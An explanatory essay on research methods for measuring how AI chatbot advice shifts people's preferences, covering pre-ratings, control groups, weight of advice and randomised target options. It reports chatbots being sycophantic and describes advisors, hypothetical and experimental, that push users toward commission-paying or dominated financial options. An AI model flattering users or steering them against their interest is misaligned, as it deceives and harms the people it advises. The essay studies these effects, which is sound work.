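# Measuring how much AI advice changes human preferences

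## What it means for AI advice to change a preference

People ask chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, for help with decisions about health, money, work and relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys and usage data suggest up to a fifth of users regularly ask for personal advice. Many people then do what the chatbot recommended. To find out how much of that agreement the advice caused, researchers record what people favour, let some of them consult an AI advisor, and compare their later preferences with those of people who consulted no advisor or a different one.

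In a hypothetical study, 100 people choose between two options, A and B. At first, 55 favour A. Each person then consults an AI advisor, which recommends A, and 70 choose A. A control group of another 100 people state their preferences at the same two points without consulting an advisor. In this group, 55 favour A at first and 60 choose it the second time.

Of 100 people advised to choose A, 70 chose it, but 55 of the 100 already favoured A before the advice. The before-after change is therefore 15 points. This overstates the effect of the advice, because the control group, which got no advice, also moved 5 points, from 55 to 60. People who answer a question a second time have had longer to think about it, and some were so close to indifferent that they could have chosen either option. The same things happened among the people who got advice, so the advice accounts for only the remaining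 10 points: (70 − 55) − (60 − 55) = 10. Since both groups started at 55, subtracting 60 from 70 gives the same answer.

Real studies report figures of all these kinds. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with the model GPT-4o. In eight versions people discussed their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% of them reported having followed the advice. Like the 70 in the invented case, that figure includes people who already meant to do what the chatbot advised, such as see a physiotherapist. In the ninth version people talked about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them reported following the chatbot's suggestions. The 16-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the advice either, because acting on a tip about a hobby differs from acting on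 one about a career. Comparing the eight advice groups with each other avoids that problem. When the model had access to personal details, 77.7% reported following its advice, against 73.6% when it had none, but this difference measures the effect of adding personal details, not of the advice itself.

### Preference, belief and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and a choice is what she does. The three are easy to confuse because they usually agree. Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus because she can read on it. One morning her phone wrongly shows that the train is cancelled, so she takes the bus. Her belief and her choice have changed, but if a friend at the bus stop asked which she would rather be on, she would still say the train.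 Her preference can also change while her choice stays the same. She may come to like the bus better but keep taking the train until her season ticket runs out.

Researchers observe only answers and actions, so what they have measured depends on the task. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. In one task, participants estimate a taxpayer's bill. This has a right answer, so a different estimate after talking to a chatbot is a changed belief. In another, participants divide $3 between themselves and a stranger. A different split may reflect a changed preference, or a changed belief about the chance that the money gets lost on the way. An average over all 30 tasks mixes changes in beliefs and preferences, so it is best read as an effect on decisions.

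### The outcome that nobody observes

The advice effect is the difference between what people prefer after the advice and what the same people would have preferred without it, or with a stated alternative to it. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes, an approach that Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, trace to the work of Fisher and Neyman in the 1920s. Each person i has two outcomes: Yᵢ(1), what she prefers if she gets the advice, and Yᵢ(0), what she prefers if she does not. In the invented case each outcome is 1 if she ends up choosing A and 0 if she chooses B. The effect of the advice on her is

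Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

which is 1 if the advice moves her to A, −1 if it moves her away from A, and 0 if it makes no difference. She either consults the advisor or she doesn't, so one of the two outcomes never comes into view. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Her answer from before the consultation cannot stand in for the missing outcome, because, as the control group showed, people's answers move without advice.

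The average over many people is within reach. Suppose first that people decide for themselves whether to consult the advisor. The difference between those who did and those who did not then has two parts:

E[Y | consulted] − E[Y | did not] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | consulted] + { E[Y(0) | consulted] − E[Y(0) | did not] }

E is the average over the people described after the bar. The first term on the right is the average effect of advice among those who consulted the AI. The term in braces is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups if nobody had received advice. If people who already lean towards A are more likely to ask about it, this term is positive and can be mistaken for persuasion.

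If the researcher randomly assigns who consults the advisor, nothing about a person affects which group she joins. The part in braces is then zero on average, and the plain difference between the groups estimates the average advice effect. Athey and Imbens attribute the special standing of experiments to this control over assignment. They also point out that some uncertainty remains even when the sample is the whole population. If the population is ten people and five of them receive the treatment, ten of the twenty potential outcomes are still missing. In the invented case, with a hundred people in each group, the difference between 70 and 60 has a standard error of nearly 7 points from chance alone, so a real trial should include more people.

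### Four explanations for agreement

When the advice and the final choice coincide, there are four possible explanations, and more than one may hold for the same person.

A person who follows an AI's advice may have agreed with it already. Conlon and Schwardmann first asked participants which way they were leaning on each task. Among those who then had no chat, people leaning towards the higher option made higher choices on average in all 30 tasks, by about one standard deviation overall. (The standard deviation measures how widely choices spread in a group.) An advisor who had recommended the option each of them already leaned towards would have looked very persuasive. Researchers can see how many people agreed from the start by recording preferences before the consultation, in the control group as well.

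When a person and an AI advisor agree, the advisor may have followed the person. Chatbots tend to support whatever the user already seems to favour, which is known as sycophancy. The chatbot in the same experiment was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option when the user was leaning that way. Randomly choosing the advisor's target option (the option it is instructed to promote) before the conversation begins prevents the user's leaning from influencing which option that is.

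A rating can also change because it was noisy. People with no settled view give different answers on different days, and extreme ratings tend to be milder the second time (regression to the mean). Some of these changes will match the advisor's recommendation by chance. A control group that rates the options twice without advice shows how much change to expect from noise alone.

The remaining explanation is that the advice had influence. How people talk about advice is not a reliable sign of this. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity after chatting with an AI model, chatting with another participant, or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human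 advice, and in 87% of the AI conversations the model affirmed what the person was planning to do. Average donations were £25.8 with AI advice, £28.3 with human advice and £30.4 with none, and the differences were small enough for chance to explain. What people intended to give before the chat strongly predicted what they gave after it.

This does not prove that the advice had no effect, because the researchers' own Bayesian analysis found only slight evidence for no difference between AI advice and no advice. The control group also made its decision without first stating a preference, so the experiment compares the groups only at the end and cannot show how much people's preferences would have changed without advice.

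### What an average can hide

The 10 points in the invented case are a net figure. The advice may have moved some people towards A and others away from it, because it irritated them or mentioned a drawback they had overlooked. The data show only the difference between these two numbers of people. Thirty of the advised people did not choose A. If all 30 would have chosen it without advice, 40 others must have switched to A. The advice could therefore have changed as few as 10 choices in a hundred or as many as 70.

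Conlon and Schwardmann found an effect of this kind. For each task they randomly assigned participants to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot instructed to be more supportive. Compared with no chat, the ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning towards the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning towards the lower option by 0.103. The two groups were of similar size in most tasks, so the average effect across all participants would have been close to zero, even though the chat brought the groups about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together. Noise cannot easily explain this, because the comparison is with people who had the same leanings but no chat, and their answers were just as free to drift.

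Splitting the results by prior preference (what a person favours before any advice) can reveal changes that the overall average does not show. It does not reveal all of them, because people with the same prior preference may also respond in opposite ways, and the results for their group show only the net change.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

An advice effect is neither good nor bad in itself. If advice moves ten people in a hundred to a different pension fund, the calculated effect is the same whether the new fund charges lower fees or pays a commission to the AI advisor's owner.

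Researchers commonly use *persuasion* to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides persuasion by the means used. Rational persuasion has open goals, relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. *Manipulation* deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails. Whether its outcome is also harmful depends on whether the person changes what she believes or does, and whether that change is against her interest.

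The line is hard to draw in practice, and researchers draw it in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. That description fits a hidden sales target well but a guilt trip less well, since the victim may see exactly what is going on. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes guilt trips and peer pressure among its ordinary examples of manipulation. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason would cover guilt trips, but it would also cover too much else. People accept most testimony at face value, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, and few would call a trusted witness a manipulator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises another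 difficult case, graphic pictures of smokers' lungs, which many people would hesitate to call manipulative even though they may give the smoker no new information. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), from which the Google DeepMind study takes its definitions, acknowledges that many real conversations contain both kinds of persuasion.

Researchers cannot tell from a shift in ratings which kind of influence produced it. To find out, they have to look at the instructions they gave the advisor and at the transcripts.

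### Why researchers measure the effect in people

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, says an AI system influences someone when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Whether an argument does this depends on who reads it, what they thought beforehand, how long the conversation has gone on and where it takes place. Several benchmarks test models for deception and manipulation. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or scenarios that researchers put to a model and score, often automatically, so it records only what the model writes. Testing the model alone is far cheaper than running trials with people, and Gausen values automated tests because a laboratory can run them regularly, but her team regards randomised trials as the gold standard for measuring the effect on people.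 The results from Google DeepMind support this view, since the frequency of manipulative tactics in the model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

Expert judgement is also a poor substitute. Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. Most (82.3%) also expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning, but the ordinary chatbot pushed them the other way.

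The donation experiment also gives a reason to distrust tests of the model on its own, because anyone relying on them would have expected it to press people to give everything away. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the AI model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an advisor. In live conversations where it suggested a sum, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisors suggested. The researchers attribute the difference to the model accommodating the person it was talking to.

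## Recording the preference before and after the advice

When researchers ask about a preference before and after the advice, the changes they can detect depend on the form of the question.

Suppose a woman who wants to exercise more is choosing between a gym, a swimming pool and a running club. She prefers the gym. An AI advisor recommends the pool, and afterwards she likes the pool more than she did before, but still a little less than the gym. Here is how she might answer in four formats.

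| Format | Before | After | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of every option, 0 to 10 | Gym 8, pool 5, club 4 | Gym 8, pool 7, club 4 | A stronger liking for an option already at 10 |
| Single choice | Gym | Gym | Any change that leaves the favourite in place |
| Split of a £50 monthly budget | Gym £40, pool £10 | Gym £30, pool £20 | Changes among people who put everything on one option |
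| Stance from 0 (certainly the gym) to 100 (certainly the pool) | 20 | 40 | Which of the two she now sees differently, and anything about the club |

Asking for a single choice is quick and close to real life, where she will probably buy one membership. But it would record no effect on her, because her preference weakened without reversing. Someone who was nearly indifferent at the start could switch choices after a much smaller change in preference.

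Ratings of every option show that her preference for the gym over the pool weakened. A preference is a comparison, so the measure is the gap between the two ratings, which fell from 3 points to 1. The pool's rating alone can mislead, because an enthusiastic advisor might raise all three ratings by two points without changing her preference. Separate ratings also show whether the advisor made the pool more attractive or the gym less attractive.

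A budget split shows degrees of preference too, and real money gives people a reason to answer carefully. The charity-donation experiment described earlier used this format. However, a split can miss changes at the extremes, because someone who would spend the whole £50 on the gym can come to like the pool much more and still spend it all on the gym.

The 0–100 stance suits questions with two sides, such as whether to change jobs. An answer of 50 is hard to interpret, though, because it could come from someone who likes both options equally, someone who feels strongly pulled both ways, or someone who has never thought about it.

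Asking people how confident they are in a choice can reveal a change even when they choose the same option twice. For example, the woman might choose the gym with a confidence of 90 out of 100 and later choose it again with a confidence of 60. The wording of the question matters, because she may be completely sure that she slightly prefers the gym. "How strongly do you prefer it?" measures her preference more directly than "How sure are you that it is the best option?", which partly measures a belief.

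Researchers also have to decide how long before the advice to ask participants for their preference. If researchers ask a few minutes before, little else can change a participant's preference in between, but she will remember her first answer. If they ask a week before, she may have forgotten it, but something other than the advice may have changed her preference in the meantime, and some participants will not come back. In either case, it is best to ask before participants know which advisor they will get, so that this knowledge cannot affect the first answer.

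### First answer, advice, final answer

Many experiments on advice follow what psychologists call the judge-advisor procedure. The "judge", who is the person making the decision, answers a question, receives advice, and then answers the same question again.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, used the procedure to study AI models that sometimes decline to give advice. They analysed the answers of 455 Americans who each made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to take out. For each decision, a participant chose one of four or five options and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. She then saw the AI model's message and the question again, with her first choice already filled in, and could keep or change it. One randomly assigned group got advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI withheld advice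 on two of the first six decisions.

The researchers measured how often participants accepted advice on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice and the AI always recommended something other than the participant's first choice. Each question had two good answers, so the AI could recommend one to anyone who had picked the other. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% switched to the recommended option if the AI had always given advice on earlier decisions, and 53.3% switched if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

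Because the advice always contradicted the participant's first choice, nobody who had agreed with it from the start could be counted as persuaded. But this also meant that people with different preferences received different advice. The design also cannot show how advice affects people who already agree with it, who might become more certain. The percentages alone do not measure the effect of advice, because no group made the last two decisions without it. The 15-point difference among the self-rated experts is the effect of having interacted with an AI that sometimes abstains.

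The study also shows that a single choice is a limited measure of preference. After the advice, participants rated their confidence in the AI's recommendation but not in their own final answer, so someone who kept her first choice but now seriously doubted it counted as unmoved.

### The weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers often summarise the result as the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that her final answer covers:

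weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a participant first answers 40, receives advice of 80 and then answers 50, she has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she did not move, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advice in full.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, used this measure with 87 students at the University of Osaka. The students read 30 news articles and estimated what percentage of each one was written by a human rather than an AI model. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and answered again. The average weight was 0.592 for advice from ChatGPT and 0.326 for advice from fellow students. Part of each student's pay depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer, first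 or final, so the students had a reason to take the first answer seriously. The task measures beliefs, but the same formula works for a preference on a numerical scale.

The formula can give extreme weights when the first answer is close to the advice, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Someone who first answers 78, gets advice of 80 and ends at 84 has a weight of 6 / 2 = 3. That is twelve times the weight of the person who went from 40 to 50, even though this person moved only 6 points rather than 10 and overshot the advice.

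If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Fu and Hanaki had to leave out 116 of 2,610 answers for this reason. A study of preferences could lose many more answers, because people often already favour the recommended option, and a sycophantic advisor makes agreement even more common. The average weight then describes only people whose first answer differed from the advice.

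An average weight of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because everyone may have moved halfway toward the advice, or half the participants may have adopted it while the other half ignored it. Fu and Hanaki therefore ran a second analysis that separated whether a student moved at all from how far she moved. Students were more likely to move when the advice was further from their first answer, but those who moved covered a smaller fraction of the distance.

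### Answers that change on their own

Even without advice, a person's second answer can differ from her first because she reads the question more carefully, is in a different mood, or is undecided between a 6 and a 7. Researchers call this test-retest noise.

The measured change in a person's rating includes the random error in both answers. Suppose each rating on a ten-point scale differs from the person's settled view by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The change between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.1. Around 8 in 100 people would shift by two points or more even if their preferences stayed the same. Averaging the answers to several questions about the same preference reduces this noise, and using four questions with independent errors halves its standard deviation.

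Noise can also distort the weight of advice, even when the errors cancel out. Suppose two people both have a true preference of 60, but one first answers 50 and the other 70. Both see advice of 80, ignore it, and answer 60 the second time. Their weights are 10/30 = 0.33 and −10/10 = −1, which average −0.33 and wrongly suggest that the advice moved them away from it. Some researchers limit weights to the range from 0 to 1, which here would change the average to 0.17 and wrongly suggest that the advice worked. Researchers can measure how large such errors are with a no-advice control group, by calculating weights from the advice those people would have received.

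Asking people afterwards whether the advice changed their minds is unreliable, because people often misreport changes in their own answers. In three of the experiments in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), participants stated a view on a policy, read some information, stated their view again, and then reported whether it had changed. About 30% of the second answers differed from the first. In half of those cases the participant reported no change, and in another 11% they reported a change in the wrong direction. The 30% may include real persuasion as well as test-retest noise, since some participants had read persuasive material in between.

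### Lessons from film ratings

Researchers studying recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film or product, faced these problems long before chatbots. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films. For some films, the site showed a "predicted" rating that was equal to the user's old rating, one star higher, or one star lower. It showed other films without a prediction, so the researchers could measure how much ratings drifted on their own. The new ratings shifted towards the displayed predictions.

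In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues found a similar effect on people who had not already rated the item. Participants saw a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them, watched a television programme and then rated it. Those who had seen an artificially high prediction gave higher ratings than those who had seen a low one. Participants could not rate the programme before watching it, so the researchers compared randomly assigned groups.

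In a later study by the same group, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), randomly assigned star ratings changed how much people would pay for songs, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Participants could not simply have copied the number, because a price in dollars is on a different scale from the stars. This makes it less likely that people give a programme a higher rating only because the number on the screen sticks in their minds, without liking the programme any more.

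In trials of AI advice, what the screen shows when people give their final answer can influence that answer. Fu and Hanaki marked both the first answer and the advice on the final slider, which makes it easy to choose either one. Wolczynski and colleagues filled in the first choice, so participants who did nothing kept it. A blank copy of the original question avoids both influences.

### When asking first changes the response

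A pre-rating can itself alter how people respond to the advice, which researchers call pretest sensitisation. The woman who has just given the gym an 8 may stick to it to avoid seeming fickle. She may also have thought about why she likes the gym, and so have an answer ready when the advisor praises the pool. Both would make the advice effect smaller. The pre-rating could also make the effect larger, because it may draw her attention to the decision and lead her to take the advice more seriously, or she may guess what the study is about and give the answer she thinks the researchers expect (a demand effect).

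A no-advice control group does not solve this problem if its members also give pre-ratings. The comparison is then accurate for people who rate their options before consulting an AI, which hardly anyone does outside a study.

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a solution in 1949. In his four-group design, researchers randomly decide who gets the advice and, separately, who gives a pre-rating. Here are invented average final ratings of the pool:

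| | Advice | No advice | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pre-rating | 6.7 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Without a pre-rating | 7.1 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

The sensitisation is 1.3 − 1.8 = −0.5 points, so asking first reduced the advice effect by more than a quarter. The two groups without advice differ by only 0.1 points, so the pre-rating had little effect on the final rating by itself and mainly changed how people responded to the advice.

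The design needs many participants because sensitisation is estimated as a difference between two differences, so the estimate includes noise from all four group averages. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate of −0.5 has a standard error of 0.4, so it is compatible with no sensitisation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the researchers would need about 500 people per group, or 2,000 in total.

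A small Solomon trial that finds no significant sensitisation has therefore not ruled it out. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show the same problem in a related design, where each person receives two treatments in turn and the first may influence the response to the second. Researchers often test for such carryover and pool the two rounds if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang took real data that had passed the test and created artificial carryover by subtracting 0.20 points from some second-round answers on a three-point scale, and the altered data still passed. They advise researchers to give reasons for thinking carryover is harmless and to report how much of it would overturn the conclusion. It makes sense to do the same for sensitisation in a Solomon trial.

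### How much difference does it make?

For some years, the evidence supported repeating the question. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies. The results tended to be the same, and repeating the question made them much more precise. By January 2025, 88 studies had cited the paper to justify repeated questions, according to Jordan and colleagues.

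Jordan and colleagues then ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in six short experiments on political opinions. In two of them, chosen at random for each person, participants answered only once, at the end. In the other four, they also answered an earlier question. In one experiment, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget increased their support for it. In one panel, the increase was 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 without an earlier question and 0.068 with one.

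Over all 18 combinations of experiment and panel, asking first reduced the effect by 20% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. It clearly increased the effect in only one combination. Smaller studies can easily miss a reduction of that size, which may explain why the 2021 experiments did not detect it. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, also reports small but consistent reductions.

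Asking first also cut the standard error roughly in half, so there is a trade-off. The typical error of an estimate combines its bias with its standard error. If the true effect is τ and the standard error without an earlier question is s, asking first gives the more accurate estimate when

(0.2τ)² + (s/2)² < s²,

that is, when τ is less than about 4.3 times s. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 2, s is 0.28, and the limit is an effect of about 1.2 points. A trial looking for an effect of half a point would gain from pre-ratings. In a trial with an effect as large as the 1.8 points in the Solomon example, the bias would cost more than the precision is worth. Jordan and colleagues likewise recommend repeated questions for most studies but not all. Trials of AI advice have a further reason to keep them, since without a pre-rating nobody knows which participants agreed with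 the advisor from the start.

The 20% figure may not apply to AI advice. Participants in these experiments read a sentence or two, or saw a question in two wordings, and none talked to a chatbot. A long conversation could weaken the influence of the first answer, or it could give people more chances to defend it.

### Reducing the effect of the first question

One common remedy is to put filler between the first question and the advice so that people forget what they answered. Jordan and colleagues tested this by varying how many other questions came in between, including some about American football. Adding more questions did not help, and the effects became negligibly smaller.

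Filler items can still help hide the purpose of a study. If the woman rates ten leisure activities, she has no reason to think the researchers care about swimming in particular.

Another remedy is to collect the pre-ratings in a separate survey, days or weeks earlier. Participants are then less likely to remember their answers or connect the two surveys. Jordan and colleagues asked both questions in one survey, so their results do not show whether a longer interval works better. During the interval, some participants drop out and others change their minds for unrelated reasons, so a no-advice control with the same interval is essential.

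The most informative remedy is to leave out the pre-rating for a randomly chosen half of the participants, as in Solomon's design. This lets researchers estimate sensitisation, though it doesn't prevent it. They can use the half with pre-ratings to see how the advice affected people with different prior preferences, and the other half to measure its effect on people who weren't asked for their preference beforehand.

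A similar approach works for background questions, such as how expert people feel they are. Asking these before the advice may prime people to respond to it differently, while asking them afterwards may let the advice influence the answers. In the "random placement" design discussed in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023), researchers randomly assign people to answer such questions before or after. The paper also shows how to calculate how much priming it would take to overturn a result. In one experiment, the estimate kept its sign unless asking first had affected the answers of about 20% of respondents.

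### Preferences that form during the question

The first question can only record a preference if the person already has one, and sometimes they don't. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet in each pair gave a very good chance of a small prize, and the other a poor chance of a large one. Many participants chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one, so no single ranking of the two bets fits both answers.

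In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often work out a preference when someone asks for it, and that how they are asked affects the result. For instance, people focus on the size of the prize when pricing a bet, but give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing between bets.

People may have no settled preference on many of the questions they take to AI advisors. Someone who has never thought about pension funds will still rate three of them if a researcher asks her to. If she rates them differently after talking to an AI advisor, the advisor may have helped her form her first preference, but it has not overturned a settled one.

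If a participant makes up her ratings of pension funds on the spot, comparing randomly assigned groups still works, because the answers she would give with and without advice are both well defined. But her pre-rating doesn't record a preference she already held, so the difference between her two ratings doesn't measure how far the advice moved her. Giving the first rating may also have started her thinking about pension funds, so a group without pre-ratings matters most when the options are unfamiliar.

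Before the advice, researchers can check how settled people's preferences are by asking in two formats, such as a choice and a budget split, and by allowing the answer "no preference yet". They can then report the results separately for people whose two initial answers agree and people whose answers conflict. In the second group, the advice may affect choices and budget splits differently, and researchers would have no better reason to treat one of these effects as the effect on preference than the other.

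## Choosing the advisors and the control groups

An advisor's measured effect depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose a swimming pool pays an AI company for every new member, and the company instructs its advisor to recommend the pool to people choosing between the pool and a gym. This advisor is misaligned because it serves the company's commission and not the user. For nearly everyone in the trial, the gym is cheaper and closer. After talking to the advisor, 60% of participants choose the pool. Here are invented results for six other groups researchers could randomly assign people to.

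| Comparison group | Chose the pool | Gap to 60% | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 40% | 20 points | The effect of consulting this advisor and not deciding alone |
| Chat with an AI model on an unrelated topic | 41% | 19 points | The effect of discussing the decision with this advisor, apart from any effect of chatting with an AI model |
| Static text promoting the pool | 50% | 10 points | What a conversation adds to one-sided text |
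| Neutral advisor | 45% | 15 points | The effect of the instruction to promote the pool |
| Advisor promoting the user's interest (here, the gym) | 25% | 35 points | The effect of switching the advisor from the user's side to the company's |
| Human advisor promoting the pool | 52% | 8 points | The difference between an AI and a human advisor with the same goal |

The same advisor moves people by 8 to 35 points, depending on what it is compared with. All six figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A health service deciding whether to offer this advisor needs the comparison with no advice, while a regulator considering a ban on hidden commissions needs the comparison with whatever advisor the company would run instead.

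People in a no-advice group also miss the other parts of a consultation, such as ten minutes of extra thought and the novelty of the chat. Researchers can fill the time with something irrelevant. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that argued about immigration or the minimum wage, while control participants watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) defines its effect as the difference in average opinion afterwards between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who did not. A chat about something else, like the hobby conversations in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, matches the experience of using an AI model more closely, but it still doesn't match the time spent thinking about the decision.

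If a trial can have only three groups, the misaligned advisor, the neutral advisor and no advice are a good choice. In the invented results, comparing these groups divides the 20-point effect into 5 points from consulting a neutral advisor and 15 from the instruction to promote the pool.

### Drawing the target option at random

In this example, the pool is everyone's target option. The gaps are still valid because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Problems arise when the target depends on the person.

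Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, asked Americans for their political views on a scale from 0 to 100 and then had an AI model argue with them. The model argued against whatever the participant favoured, unless the first answer lay between 40 and 60, in which case its direction was random. Among people who saw no warning about AI persuasion, views moved by an average of 8.4 points in the model's direction. Orchinik and Rand point out that this is not a clean estimate of persuasion. Regression to the mean also makes extreme answers milder, and here that counts as movement in the model's direction. (Their comparison of people with and without a warning doesn't have this problem, since the same rule applied to both groups.)

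Letting the advisor choose its own target creates the opposite problem, because a sycophantic advisor will tend to pick what the user already likes.

A random draw avoids both problems. If a coin toss decides whether a person's advisor promotes the pool or the gym, the two groups will, on average, have liked the pool equally before the advice. The draw also keeps researchers from picking a target that happens to be unusually easy to promote.

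It has a convenient mathematical consequence too. Let p be the share of people who choose the pool when the advisor promotes the pool, and q the share who choose the pool when it promotes the gym. Half the participants get each advisor, so the share who end up choosing their advisor's target is

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½(p − q).

If the advice has no influence, p equals q, and about half the participants choose the target, even if nine in ten of them love swimming. If the share who choose the target exceeds one half by more than chance can explain, the advisor must have caused the excess.

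Suppose a share p of participants choose the pool when the advisor promotes it, a share q when the advisor promotes the gym, and a share c in a control group. Compared with the control group, the advisor shifts choices by p − c towards the pool in the first case and by c − q towards the gym in the second. The average of these shifts is ½(p − q), which doesn't depend on c. With two options and a fair draw, researchers can therefore measure an advisor's average pull without a control group. They need one to measure the pull in each direction separately, which is often more important.

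Researchers should randomly assign people to advisors after the pre-rating but without using it. In a small trial, they can instead draw separately among people who prefer the pool and people who prefer the gym, assigning both advisors equally often within each set. The advisor groups then match closely on prior preference in that trial, not just on average over many possible draws.

### A chatbot that promotes the better or the worse fund

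*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a random target to study advice about index funds. Each participant had 100 units of experimental money to save in each of six periods. Participants first decided how many units to invest, then chose between two funds that followed the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

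If a participant invests x units per period, fund A leaves her with (x − 2) × 0.91 and fund B with (x − 6) × 0.97, each multiplied by the same market returns. A is better below about 67 units and B above. With 45 units, for instance, she keeps 39.1 in A and 37.8 in B before returns, and with 100 units she keeps 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B. Since the returns are identical, the better fund leaves her with more money whatever the market does, and economists call the other one dominated. The researchers could therefore tell which advice was against a participant's interest without knowing her attitude to risk.

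The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had access to the fees and the amount each participant had invested. A random draw decided whether it promoted A or B, and participants did not know that it was promoting either. The draw did not depend on the amount invested, so everyone had an even chance of getting a chatbot that promoted the better fund for them. Other participants got the same chatbot presented as their bank's, or chatted with a person who earned a commission if the participant chose a particular fund. These participants knew that the bank or person would get a bonus if they chose one of the funds, but not which one.

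| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the dominated one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Of the 300 people who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one.

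Without the no-advice group, the researchers couldn't have said how much of the 52.8-point gap came from helpful advice and how much from harmful advice, or whether people are better off without the chatbot. On these figures, consulting it helps on average as long as fewer than about 45% of such chatbots promote the dominated fund. When half of them do, as in the experiment, about 61% of users choose well, close to the 63.7% who choose well alone. If the researchers had only compared users with and without a chatbot, ignoring which fund it promoted, they would have concluded that the chatbot hardly matters.

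The baseline matters even more when the results are split by the amount invested. Among people for whom B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, which left little room for improvement. The helpful chatbot raised that share to 95.0%, while the harmful one lowered it to 48.4%. Among people for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose it without advice, perhaps because B's lower management fee attracted them. This left much more room to help than to harm, and the shares choosing A were 74.4% with the helpful chatbot and 15.8% with the harmful one. Without a baseline, the two groups would have looked similar, because the gap between the chatbots was 46.6 points in the first group and 58.6 in the second.

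The option the chatbot promoted had to vary because most people in both groups chose B without any advice. If the chatbot had always promoted B, most participants would have appeared to follow it even if it had no influence.

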